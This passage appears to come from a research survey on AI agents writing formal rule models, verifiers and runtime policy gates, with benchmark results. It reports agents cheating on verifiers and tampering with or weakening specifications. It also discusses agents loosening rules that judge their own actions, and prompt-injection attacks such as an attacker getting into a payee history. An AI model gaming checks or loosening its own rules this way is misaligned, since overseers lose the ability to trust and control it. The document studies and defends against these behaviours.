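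SpecGuard looks for the contradiction before the agent starts. One AI agent turns the description into a formal specification without seeing the tests, and another formalises the tests. A third connects the two versions, and the proof checker Lean confirms whether they conflict. These are the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with a majority vote of five judgements by the same model:

| Outcome | SpecGuard | Judging directly |
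|---|---|---|
| Contradiction wrongly cleared | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| No verdict on a contradictory task | 34.9% | 0% |
| False alarm on an unaltered task | 6.0% | 2.3% |

SpecGuard found 57% of the contradictions and proved 51%. Much of its advantage comes from giving no verdict when it can't reach one. On 22 real conflicts from public software projects, it found nine, wrongly reported no conflict in one, and gave no verdict on 12.

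A proof that two formal texts conflict shows that the originals conflict only if the formal texts preserve their meaning. Biyani and Dvijotham checked 60 of the proved cases and judged 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious. Of 99 wrong verdicts, 69% came from errors in matching the two texts to each other, and none came from the proof checker.

The same method should work for rule models. Two authors could formalise a policy separately, and software could search for a state in which one version allows an action and the other refuses it. That search would find both permissive and restrictive errors. In SpecGuard, though, the same language model fills all three roles, so the two versions could share a misreading. Agreement between them would be more convincing if different models wrote them, or if a person wrote one.

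### Keeping the verifier out of the agent's reach

A good test is of little use if the agent can alter it or the evidence it relies on. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents try to cheat on 1,860 computer tasks without showing them the verifiers' code. The agents cheated successfully on 409 of the tasks (22%).

As a first defence, the researchers run the agent in one sandbox and the verifier in another that the agent can't change. They copy across only the files the task is supposed to produce. Then one AI agent repeatedly looks for ways to cheat and another repairs the verifier. Both of these agents used GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model than those in the final test. The table shows Claude Opus 5's success rate per attempt on 102 tasks.

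| Claude Opus 5 | Original | After separation | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats, no help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Cheats, with published tricks | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Cheats, with the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Solves the task honestly | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Separation nearly stopped the published tricks but did little against an attacker who could read the verifier. The third row is the relevant one for rule models, because an agent that wrote the rules knows exactly what is in them. A legality check for one action in a known state should be harder to attack than these verifiers, which have to inspect whatever files an agent leaves behind. But the facts about the state must come from somewhere the agent can't write to, because an agent that can mark its own refund as approved will get past even a perfect rule about approvals.

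Repairs can also make a verifier too strict. Zeng and colleagues accept a repair only after a review, a replay of known honest solutions, and a fresh attempt by an agent that hasn't seen the verifier. Without these checks, honest success fell from 91.2% to 71.2% because the repaired verifiers rejected good work. Developers of a rule model can easily copy the replay by keeping a file of actions that were rightly allowed and running it after every change.

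Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, protect the specification from tampering. Their system extracts the specification from each submitted program and compares it with the original to catch any clause that was dropped, weakened, strengthened or added. The scoring also removes the incentive to tamper. A proved program with an intact specification scores from 2 to 3, an honest partial proof scores from 0 to 1, and a program that passes by altering its specification scores from −1 to 0.

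With this reward, a 35-billion-parameter model went from proving 66.1% of held-out Dafny problems to proving 93.5%. In a harder task, agents had to repair real software and also prove a formal model of the required behaviour. With help from a second model trained to write proofs, their best results were 88.1% for completed proofs but only 72.5% for repairs that passed the project's own tests. A valid proof of an intact specification is therefore imperfect evidence that the real software works.

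Comparing clauses protects a rule model only after someone has approved a version of it, because a first draft has no approved version to compare with.

### When the author is judged by its own rules

There seems to be no published experiment in which an agent writes the rules later used to judge its own actions and would benefit from loosening them. The central risk of letting agents write their own rule models is therefore inferred from related results.

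Lou and colleagues come closest to such an experiment, since their language model writes the code that blocks its own illegal moves. But the real game still checks every move, so the model gains nothing by writing a looser rule. There is no such check when an agent formalises a refund policy. If the agent's version allows a payment that the policy forbids, the payment goes through.

An agent may be more likely to reinterpret a condition than to delete it. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent, running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, that chose an implementation that didn't meet a requirement. The agent had assumed something the task's documents didn't support, and under that assumption the implementation complied. The result failed two of 69 tests. The requirement never changed, so comparing clauses would not have revealed the problem.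 An agent writing a rule model could similarly decide that a manager on a lunch break counts as "on duty".

Training could create an incentive to write empty rules. *SpecRL* (2026) trains models to write specifications and points out that an empty specification that passes verification can receive a higher reward than a meaningful one that fails, so it gives empty ones no reward. This precaution is based on how the reward works and doesn't show how often a model would exploit the reward.

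An agent writing a rule model would be tempted to add preconditions if it had to make a proof easier, because the program would then have fewer cases to handle. If it needed approval for its own actions, it would be tempted to remove preconditions instead. A reviewer who has learned to look for one of these changes could miss the other.

Language models change a specification's meaning by accident often enough that a single missing condition is weak evidence of a deliberate change. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked language models to complete the specifications of 303 functions written in C. The models preserved the intended meaning of the preconditions and postconditions in 92% of cases. They had no incentive to change the meaning, and the changes in the other 8% didn't necessarily loosen the specifications.

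For this reason, a direct experiment would need a control group. Researchers could write a policy with a known correct formal version and have the same language model formalise it many times. In half the runs, the language model would also have a task that is easier if one particular rule is missing, and would know that the rule model it writes will determine what it may do. If the language model omits that rule more often in those runs than in the others, but formalises the remaining rules equally accurately, it is loosening rules in its own favour. The policies Arunkumar and colleagues used would be suitable, because a program can compare two versions on every combination of features.

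## Whether people and other models can spot a wrong rule

Overseers usually have no correct version to compare a new rule model with, so someone has to read the rules and notice what is wrong. The case for explicit rule models depends on people being able to do this, but researchers have rarely tested whether they can. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, examined 25 papers that describe formal specifications as interpretable by people. None included a test of this on anyone but its own authors, so Siu and colleagues ran an experiment.

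### Capture the flag

Some of the 62 participants were volunteers from the general public, and others came from research groups in formal methods. Each judged 30 items from a set of 60. An item showed the start of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, with a list of constraints on the blue team's movements. To win, blue has to reach the flag and bring it home while avoiding the red robots, which never move. Participants chose one of three answers:

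- The constraints are valid, because every plan that meets them wins.
- They are invalid, because no plan can meet them.
- They are invalid, because some plan meets them and still loses.

The constraints were in *signal temporal logic*, a notation for what must happen and when. Here is an invented item of the same kind, in which a blue robot starts at home:

```
F[0,20] at-flag  and  F[0,20] at-home  and  G[0,20] not near-red
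```

F[0,20] means "at some point in the first 20 steps", and G[0,20] means "at every point". The constraints require the robot to reach the flag, be at home and keep away from red. The robot starts at home, so it meets the second constraint without moving. If it walks to the flag and stays there, it meets all three constraints but doesn't win. The third answer is therefore right, but anyone who pictures the robot going to the flag and back will probably answer "valid".

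On average, participants got 45% of the items right, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing would give 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, which is higher than the participants' average.

Most of the mistakes were dangerous ones, in which participants approved a specification that allowed blue to lose. They were usually wrong about such specifications but usually right about valid ones, and the effect was large. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This *approval bias* makes permissive errors harder to catch. In the locked room, a reviewer who checks only the plan take-key, unlock, enter will find nothing wrong with the draft that lacks the key condition.

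Familiarity with formal methods helped only a little (its rank correlation with the score was 0.28). The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar were very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong. Education predicted accuracy in the main analysis, though its simple correlation with the score wasn't significant.

The symbols don't seem to have been the main difficulty. Some items presented the constraints in indented English or as a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but neither format made them significantly more accurate. Longer formulas didn't make them significantly less accurate either, although the longest had only 49 symbols.

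### Would Python or PDDL be easier?

Checking a single rule is probably easier than the participants' task, which required them to consider every plan the constraints allowed over a whole game. Someone reviewing the unlock action can ask whether the agent may take that action in a particular state. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people trained in temporal logic judged whether a given sequence of events satisfied a formula. Those people did better, although they had only two answers to choose from, and they still had more trouble recognising mismatches than matches.

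The capture-the-flag participants were also new to the task, couldn't run anything, and lost only a small bonus for a wrong answer. A reviewer of a Python rule model can run it and may have more at stake.

On the other hand, a real rule model is much longer than 49 symbols. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* also reports that programmers have trouble judging assertions, which are part of ordinary code. There seems to be no published experiment in which people look for planted errors in a PDDL domain or a Python rule model, so the 45% isn't a good estimate for either. The approval bias seems more likely to carry over than the figure, since it has also appeared among people trained in other notations.

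### Training and expert review

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve people's performance with active learning, a standard teaching method. Average accuracy was 65%, but it didn't differ significantly between the groups given active learning, active learning plus feedback, or neither, so the higher average can't be attributed to the training. *Tempus fugit* (2026) presents a computer game that teaches people to read temporal logic, but leaves measuring how well they learn to later research.

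Careful review can find errors. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a reviewer working without a language model compared 300 plain-English problem descriptions with their formal versions in Lean and found errors in 21 of the formal versions. An attempted proof exposed one more, and nobody knows how many errors both methods missed. Nine of the errors were in specifications that had already been through a successful proof, which only established agreement with the wrong statement.

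Experts can also approve a specification that is too weak. *Intent Formalization* gives the example of a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it. Automated tests that altered the outputs exposed this weakness and found other errors that the human labelling had missed.

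This is the approval bias again, or something very similar. Every condition in the specification was true of a correct program, and the reviewers had to notice that a condition was missing.

### Language models as reviewers

In an early test, a language model did badly at finding wrong rules, even though the prompt gave the example of unlocking a door without holding a key. Hu and colleagues ran the test before building their benchmark of PDDL domains. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some domains, then asked a language model and human annotators to look for errors of meaning.

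The language model correctly judged 55% of the domains. It flagged 45% of the faulty ones, and 56% of the domains it flagged were faulty. These figures imply that about half the domains were faulty and that the model also flagged about 35% of the correct ones, so it did barely better than a coin toss. The percentages would fit a sample of only 40 domains, so they are rough, and the models are now old.

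Newer models do much better on a related task. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested an earlier method, HoarePrompt, on 557 programs from coding contests. In HoarePrompt, a language model describes in English what is true at each point in a program, then decides whether the program meets its requirement. With GPT-5.5, the method approved 87.5% of the correct programs and 6.4% of the incorrect ones. With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, it approved 20% of the incorrect ones.

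More reasoning didn't help. When the method also worked through loops step by step, GPT-5.5 approved 34% of the incorrect programs.

These reviews check programs against detailed contest problems, which are clearer than most company policies. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) recommends having language models flag suspicious specifications for people, who then check them and make the final decision.

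### Translating the rules back into English

A reviewer who has just read that a contract should sort a list expects to see sorting. In *claimcheck*, the model that translates the formal text into English therefore does not see the requirement. A second model then compares the translation with the requirement, without access to the formal text.

In one example, a method should remove the first element of an array. The contract has the right form, but it keeps every element except the last. The first model therefore describes a method that removes the last element, and the second model detects the difference.

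The benchmark has 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal texts in four languages. About a third of the formal texts are rewrites with the same meaning, so a judge can't do well by assuming that any odd-looking text is wrong. The table compares *claimcheck* with a single language model that receives the requirement and the formal text together. Both received the same advice about which rewrites are harmless.

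| Formal language | Reviewer | Faulty texts caught | False alarms on faithful texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | One model sees both | 92% | 14% |
| Dafny | *claimcheck* | 95% | 8% |
| Lean | One model sees both | 96% | 30% |
| Lean | *claimcheck* | 88% | 13% |

Across the four languages, *claimcheck* raised false alarms on 8% to 22% of the faithful texts. Most of its advantage over the single model comes from disputing fewer faithful texts. In Lean, however, it missed almost three times as many faulty texts as the single model did. An overseer worried about permissive errors might consider that a bad tradeoff.

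The share of faulty texts caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points when the researchers showed the first model the requirement, so hiding it matters. But a better judge may make the translation unnecessary. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, adding a translation changed the average score by less than a point, although the judge was also given the formal text in that comparison.

Suppose a rule model has 200 rules, ten of them wrong. At the Dafny rates, *claimcheck* would flag nine or ten of the wrong rules and about 16 of the correct ones. A person could then read about 25 rules carefully instead of 200, but there would still be a fair chance that one of the unread rules was wrong.

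Real rule models may also be harder to translate than the benchmark's examples, which are single contracts and theorems short enough to compare with their requirements at a glance. A rule in a large Python file may depend on several helper functions, and the translator has to understand all of them. Comparing the requirement with the code also can't reveal a rule that is missing from both.

### When the existing software is wrong

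An organisation that wants a rule model often has old software as well as a written policy. Suppose the policy allows only the duty manager into the store room, but the software opens the door for any member of staff. A language model that reads both might copy the software's mistake into the rules.

Wang and colleagues tested this with 903 incorrect programs that people had written for coding contests. They gave each program and its requirement to three language models, without saying the program was wrong, and asked for a formal specification. A faithful specification should make verification fail, because the program doesn't do what the requirement asks. If verification succeeds, the specification either repeats the program's error or is too weak to expose it.

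| Language model | Faithful specification | Copied the program's error | Too weak to expose the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 235 (26%) | 27 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 222 (25%) | 48 | 35 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 219 (24%) | 36 | 33 |

The remaining specifications had invalid syntax, failed for the wrong reasons, or were too hard to classify. GPT-5.5 wrote 303 of the unclassifiable ones, so its true rate of faithful specifications may be higher. The models ran with their reasoning mode off. An automated procedure assigned the labels, and it agreed only moderately with human judgement.

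Only 4% to 9% of the wrong programs passed verification overall. But for the simplest programs, those with no branches or loops, the wrong program passed with 43% of GPT-5.4-mini's valid specifications. Failed proofs probably explain much of the difference, since long programs often fail verification whatever the specification contains. Legality rules are often short, so they may be more like the simple programs.

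The researchers then had the models work out the requirement before looking at the code. This made almost no difference, perhaps because the models still saw the code before writing the final specification. Repeated repair raised the overall share of faithful specifications from 25% to 29%, but GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with it. It might be safer to formalise the policy without showing the author the old software, and then compare the two.

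When the code is correct, passing verification is also weak evidence that a specification is good. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,936 specifications of Java methods that had passed verification. Language models wrote most of them, and two older tools wrote the rest. Of these specifications, 22.7% placed no condition on the result, and only 35.6% both accepted most correct results and rejected most wrong ones.

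In one example, a method swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters alone. The generated precondition rejects a plus sign, which the method handles correctly. The postcondition requires only that a lower-case letter become some capital letter, so it would accept turning "b" into "Q". The specification needs a looser precondition and a tighter postcondition, but a reviewer who noticed only one fault would make only one of these changes.

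### Judging examples instead of rules

Intent formalization means turning what a user informally wants into specifications a machine can check. These range from a few example inputs and outputs to a complete formal language. *Intent Formalization* points out that only the user can ultimately decide whether a specification is right, so it suggests asking the user questions that are easy to answer.

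TiCoder, a tool from the same line of research, has a language model write several candidate programs and then looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. For a request to find the elements shared by two lists, it might show the user [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] with the output [2,2]. If the user says that output is wrong, the tool discards the candidates that keep duplicates.

In a study with 15 professional developers, participants correctly judged 40% of the AI-written code without the tool and 84% with it. The study was small and used short benchmark programs, but the improvement was much larger than Hurley and colleagues got from teaching people to judge formulas.

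The same approach should suit legality rules. If one draft of the locked room requires the agent to have the key and another doesn't, software can prompt the overseer to say whether the agent may unlock the door while the key is on its hook. The overseer doesn't need to know PDDL to answer. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) applies a similar idea to temporal logic. The user labels example sequences of events as acceptable or not, and each label eliminates every candidate formula inconsistent with it. This can quickly narrow down millions of candidates.

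Both methods can generate questions only about differences between the candidates. If every draft lets any member of staff into the store room, the user is never asked who may enter. Both methods also rely on the user answering correctly, so a manager who misremembers the refund limit will eliminate the correct rule.

Some examples can be checked without asking anyone. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested specifications that language models wrote for 164 programming problems. To pass, a specification had to accept every known correct result and reject every deliberately altered one. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28% of the problems.

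That figure understates the model's ability. A result was accepted only if a language model found a formal proof for it. Only 30% of the specifications that human experts had written and reviewed passed even the first half of the test. A proof attempt can fail because the specification is bad or because the prover is weak. A legality check in Python avoids this problem because a tester can run it on each example.

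### Comparing independent versions

With the OpenWorld simulators, the majority answer among 30 programs was always correct. But Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* that voting doesn't always work.

A language model was asked 30 times to formalise the same task, which was to find the last place in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is none. Eight of the answers made the same mistake of allowing −1 even when such a place existed. Only five were correct, so a vote would have chosen the wrong version.

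Dai and colleagues try to prevent shared mistakes by making the model formalise the task in two specially built languages. Both languages can express the requirement, but they structure the same rule differently, so the model can't just reword its first answer. The system accepts a specification only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent.

With this method, the share of accepted specifications that were correct was 12% higher than with the best alternative on one benchmark and 43% higher on a harder one. On the harder benchmark, accepted specifications that allowed every correct result they were tested on rejected an average of 96% of the faulty programs, up from 78%. The two versions sometimes disagree because a requirement is ambiguous, and a person can then clarify it.

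The system still builds both languages from pieces of the model's first attempts. If all of those attempts contain the same misreading of the policy, the final versions may well contain it too. Even versions written independently would share any gap in the policy itself.

### Which faults each method can miss

The table applies the four methods to three faults in the locked room, which involve the key, the lamp and the duty manager. Only the key is a written requirement, but everybody in the building knows the rule about the duty manager.

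| Method | Missing key condition | Needless lamp condition | Unwritten rule about the duty manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the source | Easy to overlook, because the correct plan still works | Visible, if the reader questions it | Found only if the reader knows the rule and thinks of it |
| Comparing a back-translation with the requirement | Usually found, unless the translator assumes a key | Usually found as an extra condition | Missed, because neither text mentions it |
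| Judging example actions | Found if an example tries the door without the key | Found if an example has a dark hall | Found if an example has someone else at the door and the judge knows the rule |
| Comparing independent versions | Found unless every version omits the key | Found unless every version adds the lamp | Missed if every author uses the same written policy |

The methods work well together. Software can compare several versions, and a person can judge the actions on which they differ. That person should also add cases from experience, especially actions that someone took but shouldn't have, because these may expose a rule that every version lacks.

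The wording of the reviewer's task may matter too. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid, so that they can't approve everything. They also suggest learning from auditors, who are trained to find broken rules. A reviewer of the locked room could be required to name one action that the rule model allows but the building's manager would forbid. Nobody seems to have tested whether this reduces the approval bias, but it would keep a reviewer from finishing as soon as the normal plan works.

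## Compiled rules in front of tool-using agents

Unlike the games in the *AutoHarness* experiments, business software often doesn't enforce the rules. An agent that handles flight bookings or shop orders acts by calling *tools*, which are functions that read or change a company's records. A tool for cancelling reservations may check only that the reservation exists. Such a tool will carry out a cancellation that company policy forbids and return no error.

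For these agents, "legal" means that a policy permits an action, as in the rule about the duty manager, rather than that the environment makes it possible, as in the rule about the key. The policy rules are the ones that matter here.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied this problem in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. The agent receives a written policy and a set of tools, and its score depends mainly on whether the database ends up in the right state. When GPT-4o mini handled the airline tasks, 78% of its failures left the database wrong without any error message. The researchers then wrote four *gates* by hand. Each gate reads the proposed tool call and the current records, then either allows the call or refuses it and gives a reason.

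The gates raised success from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was almost the same in a second set of runs. Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation gate, whose 161 refusals were all correct. Another gate was right only 5% of the time. Gates added little in the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already enforce their own rules.

Putting the policy in an agent's prompt isn't enough to make the agent follow it. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that had the policy in its prompt. The agent still carried out forbidden tool calls in 13% to 15% of the conversations designed to provoke them, and it refused about 9% of harmless requests.

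### From a policy sentence to a rule

Writing every gate by hand is slow, so Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, had a language model do most of the work. All three work for a company, Corners, which has published the resulting rules but keeps the system's code private. NOMOS turns a policy into gates in four steps:

1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model, Gemma 4 26B, turns each clause into candidate rules. For each rule it picks a condition from a fixed list that people wrote, and names the tools that the rule should guard. It does this five times.
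3. A program compares each candidate with the descriptions of the tools and repairs or rejects the faulty ones. It then keeps the rules that most of the five runs produced.
4. The program writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence it came from, and a report of every repair and rejection.

One of the airline rules amounts to this:

```
forbid  update_reservation_flights
when    cabin_is_basic_economy
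source  "Basic economy flights cannot be modified."
```

The check doesn't use a language model. The gate takes its facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, so the agent can't satisfy a rule by claiming the customer agreed. When the gate blocks a call, the agent receives the rule and its source sentence and can try something else.

Only 10 of 79 candidate rules for the airline and 5 of 53 for the shop survived. Most of the others were duplicates, as expected after five runs over the same policy. Merging duplicates removed 42 airline candidates and 45 shop candidates, and the program rejected another 27 for the airline and 3 for the shop. The table counts the candidates with structural defects, some of which the program could repair.

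| Defect | Airline | Retail | Effect if enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 | Nobody can ever meet the condition |
| The rule demands confirmation for a lookup | 5 | 0 | The customer must approve a flight-status check |
| The condition needs an argument that the tool doesn't take | 8 | 1 | The rule blocks the tool permanently |
| No tool can ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 | The rule blocks the tool permanently |
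| The rule covers every tool, and the program can't narrow it | 11 | 2 | The rule applies where the policy never intended |

The clearest example comes from the retail policy, which requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. But the agent can only authenticate a customer by using one of two tools, which look up customers by email or by name and postcode, and the rule blocked those too. The program repaired the rule by removing the two tools from the list of tools it blocked.

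Yu and colleagues also tried skipping these checks on a separate set of candidates. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not work. A larger commercial model made two of the same kinds of mistake, so the rules still need checking even when a better model writes them.

A mismatch between a condition and a tool can also make a rule too loose. In a later experiment with office software, one condition read an argument called `recipient`, but the email tool's argument was called `recipients`. The gate in that experiment treated a missing value as harmless, so the rule never blocked an email. With this and similar faults in the rules, planted instructions succeeded in 7.7% of trials, compared with 7.3% with no gate. A person reading the rule would probably miss the fault, but a program could find it by comparing the argument names in the rule with those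 in the tool.

The checks examine one rule at a time, so two rules can each pass and still block each other's tools. They also can't verify whether a condition has the same meaning as the policy sentence.

### Fewer violations and fewer actions

Yu and colleagues measured violations independently by applying a separate, handwritten set of rules to the recorded conversations. The table covers *writes*, which are calls to tools that change records. The policy requires the customer's explicit "yes" before a change, and the sixth column shows the violation rate if one "yes" can count for several announced changes.

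| Domain | Gate | Writes | Violations | Violation rate | Rate if one "yes" covers several writes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | No | 353 | 234 | 66.3% | 36.8% | 39.2% |
| Airline | Yes | 116 | 3 | 2.6% | 2.6% | 47.6% |
| Retail | No | 611 | 188 | 30.8% | 13.6% | 52.4% |
| Retail | Yes | 582 | 40 | 6.9% | 5.3% | 50.2% |

The fall in airline writes from 353 to 116 needs careful interpretation, because a guard can look safe by refusing everything (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *EvoSafeHarness*). The airline gate refused 226 attempted writes, yet the agent completed slightly more tasks. The increase on single attempts could be due to chance, but the gains in completing a task two, three or four times in a row were statistically significant.

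The airline tasks seem to reward inaction. Llama 3.3 70B, working behind the same gate, made only 28 writes to the database in 250 conversations but completed 117 tasks. At least 89 of those tasks were therefore completed without a write, presumably because the customer had asked for something the policy forbids. Results might be worse for an airline whose customers mostly make ordinary requests.

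The retail figures are better evidence that the gate can separate good writes from bad ones, because violations fell from 188 to 40 while the number of writes barely changed.

The hand-written rules shared some faults with the compiled ones, so comparing the two sets could not reveal those faults. Both sets omitted a retail rule about where refunds may go and a rule against exchanging an item for itself. The researchers found these permissive errors only when they had another language model review a sample of calls. After they added the two rules to the hand-written set, the retail violation rate with the gate rose from 3.3% to the 6.9% in the table.

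Both sets of rules also contained an error that made them too restrictive. The rule about basic economy blocks every use of the tool that updates a reservation's flights, but that tool also changes the cabin, which the policy allows. The hand-written rules matched all 228 refusals that the compiled rules made on the airline recordings, and at least four of those refusals were wrong for this reason.

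### Replaying successful conversations

NOMOS has another test for rules that refuse too many calls. Before using the rules, it replays recorded conversations in which the agent completed its task without a gate, and counts the calls each rule would have refused.

During development, this exposed a bad rule for a telephone company. The policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The language model produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they are legitimate. The rule passed every structural check, but on replay it refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition applied to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it refused none of 44 calls. Yu and colleagues concluded that a repair should remove the condition from the payment request tool and keep it on the line restoration tool.

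Because the payment rule was backwards, it would also have allowed requests when no bill was overdue, but the replay detected only the wrongful refusals. If the rule had been missing, the replay would not have detected the problem. Translating the rule back into English might have exposed both the wrongful refusals and the wrongful approvals.

The replay flags a rule only if the rule refuses at least 90% of a tool's calls in successful conversations, so it misses a rule that wrongly refuses half of them. No airline or retail rule reached the threshold, so the replay changed nothing in the results above. The airline rule about confirmation came closest. It refused five of six bookings because it requires a fresh "yes" for every write.

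### Other ways to divide the work

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses rules written in the language of the proof checker Lean. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which a language model writes a Python rule and a formal contract for it. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) presents a checker for a voice assistant that controls a car.

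| System | Who writes the rules | What is proved | What a language model decides at run time | Cost to legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS, by Yu and colleagues | A language model, using conditions that people wrote | Nothing; a program checks for structural defects | Nothing | No significant loss on τ²-bench, but large losses in messaging |
| LeanGuard, by Sankar and colleagues | A language model drafts them, and people correct them | The checker applies the rules exactly as defined | In the τ²-bench tests, whether the customer consented | No significant loss on τ²-bench with explanations for refusals |
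| VeriGuard, by Miculicich and colleagues | A language model | The code meets a contract that a language model also wrote | The values a rule needs, such as an email's recipients | In one test, 5% to 9% of blocked actions were permitted |
| In-car checker, by Bouchekir and colleagues | A language model, at the start of a conversation | Nothing | Whether uncertain objections stand | Six times as long per turn |

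LeanGuard's proof shows that, for every possible history of calls, the checker allows a call exactly when the rules, interpreted in a formal logic of time, allow it. It doesn't show that the 45 rules for τ²-bench match the written policies, so people reviewed them. In 1,390 conversations without the guard, agents carried out at least 33 calls that the rules forbid. With LeanGuard they carried out none, which follows from the design.

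That 33 is much smaller than the 234 airline violations in the NOMOS experiment, which had only 250 conversations. The two studies used different agents and also counted violations differently. Sankar and colleagues left out consent because they couldn't judge from the recordings whether a customer had given it. In NOMOS, missing confirmation accounts for 61% of the airline refusals. An overseer who compares violation rates needs to know which rules each study counted.

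VeriGuard proves that policy code satisfies a contract, but language models wrote both, so the proof would not catch a misreading of the policy that they share. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that users must check the contract by hand. When they added VeriGuard's stages one at a time and tested each version against planted attacks, generated tests and other repairs reduced successful attacks to zero before the proof stage was added. A language model that simply judged each action also stopped every attack, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents completed 40.2% of their tasks under that judge, compared with 63.3% under VeriGuard.

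The in-car checker also enforces *obligations*, which require an action instead of forbidding one. One rule requires the assistant to close any window that is more than 20% open when the air conditioning goes on. Suppose the four windows are 25%, 100%, 0% and 10% open, and the assistant proposes only to turn on the air conditioning. The checker returns the draft with two calls to add, one to close each of the first two windows.

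To do this, the checker has to predict an action's effects as well as check its preconditions. If the assistant proposes opening every window to 50% at once, the checker works out the resulting positions and requires all four to be closed. When it can't predict an effect, it marks the affected facts as unknown.

The car's policy is compiled into rules during the first turn of a conversation, so nobody can review the rules before they are first used. In a competition with 30 hidden tasks, the assistant succeeded in all three attempts on 16 tasks and at least once on 24, compared with 15 and 20 for the organisers' baseline. Each attempt used 362,000 tokens, up from 82,000, and each turn took 19.2 seconds instead of 3.2.

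### A correct rule with the wrong facts

A store-room gate may correctly apply a rule that admits only the duty manager and still let in a thief if the record identifies the thief as the duty manager. Researchers call the task of supplying accurate facts *state grounding*. LeanGuard's theorem assumes that the software reporting those facts is accurate.

Consent is particularly hard to establish because it arises in conversation. In LeanGuard's tests, a separate language model read the dialogue in place of a confirmation screen, and it sometimes recorded consent wrongly. In one case it recorded an approval but left out the customer's payment limit, and the guard let the call through even though the rule requiring confirmation was correct.

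VeriGuard uses a language model to extract most of the facts its rules use. In an example in its prompt, the request is to email "Dona Jhonson", and the model extracts the recipient as dona@example.com, an address that doesn't appear in the request. If the agent sends the message to a private account instead, a rule that permits only company addresses would still approve it, because the rule checks the guessed address. Reading the recipient from the email tool's arguments would avoid this.

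NOMOS avoids language models here, but simple text matching makes mistakes too. One rule let the agent delete only files that the user had named. In one test, the user asked it to delete file 11, and the gate refused. The agent then deleted file 1 instead, and the gate allowed it because the number 1 appeared in the request as part of a numbered list.

An attacker might also corrupt the facts directly. The NOMOS banking rules allow payments to anyone in the account's transaction history. Yu and colleagues warn that an attacker could send the customer a small payment to get into that history, and then receive money under the rule. Their tests didn't include this attack, but in 8 of 288 test conversations, a planted instruction led the agent to pay someone already in the history.

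Designers also have to decide what happens when a fact is missing or the check breaks. LeanGuard refuses the call, while Reddy and colleagues' gates allow it and log the error. In NOMOS, a missing fact blocks a call if the rule states a requirement, but not if it states a prohibition, so the compiler writes confirmation and authorisation rules as requirements when it can.

The IBM-linked system in *Think Before You Act* (2026) gives the agent even more leeway. The system can send a proposed change back twice, but the next proposal goes through without a check. This limit prevents endless loops and may suit a company that mainly wants better service. An overseer couldn't rely on it, because an agent could get a change through by proposing it a third time.

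### The cost of refusing

Rules against planted instructions can interfere with an agent's normal work when that work resembles the attack. Yu and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the documents and messages an agent reads. AgentDojo has no written policies, so they wrote their own.

| Tasks | Attacks that succeed, without and with the gate | Harmless tasks completed, without and with the gate |
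|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack messaging | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

The losses in banking and travel could be due to chance, but those in office work and messaging are too large to be chance. Most of the rules allow the agent to act only on people, links and files that the user named. A Slack user might ask the agent to summarise an article that Bob posted. The agent has to find the link by reading Bob's message, which is also how it would find an attacker's link, so the rule blocks both.

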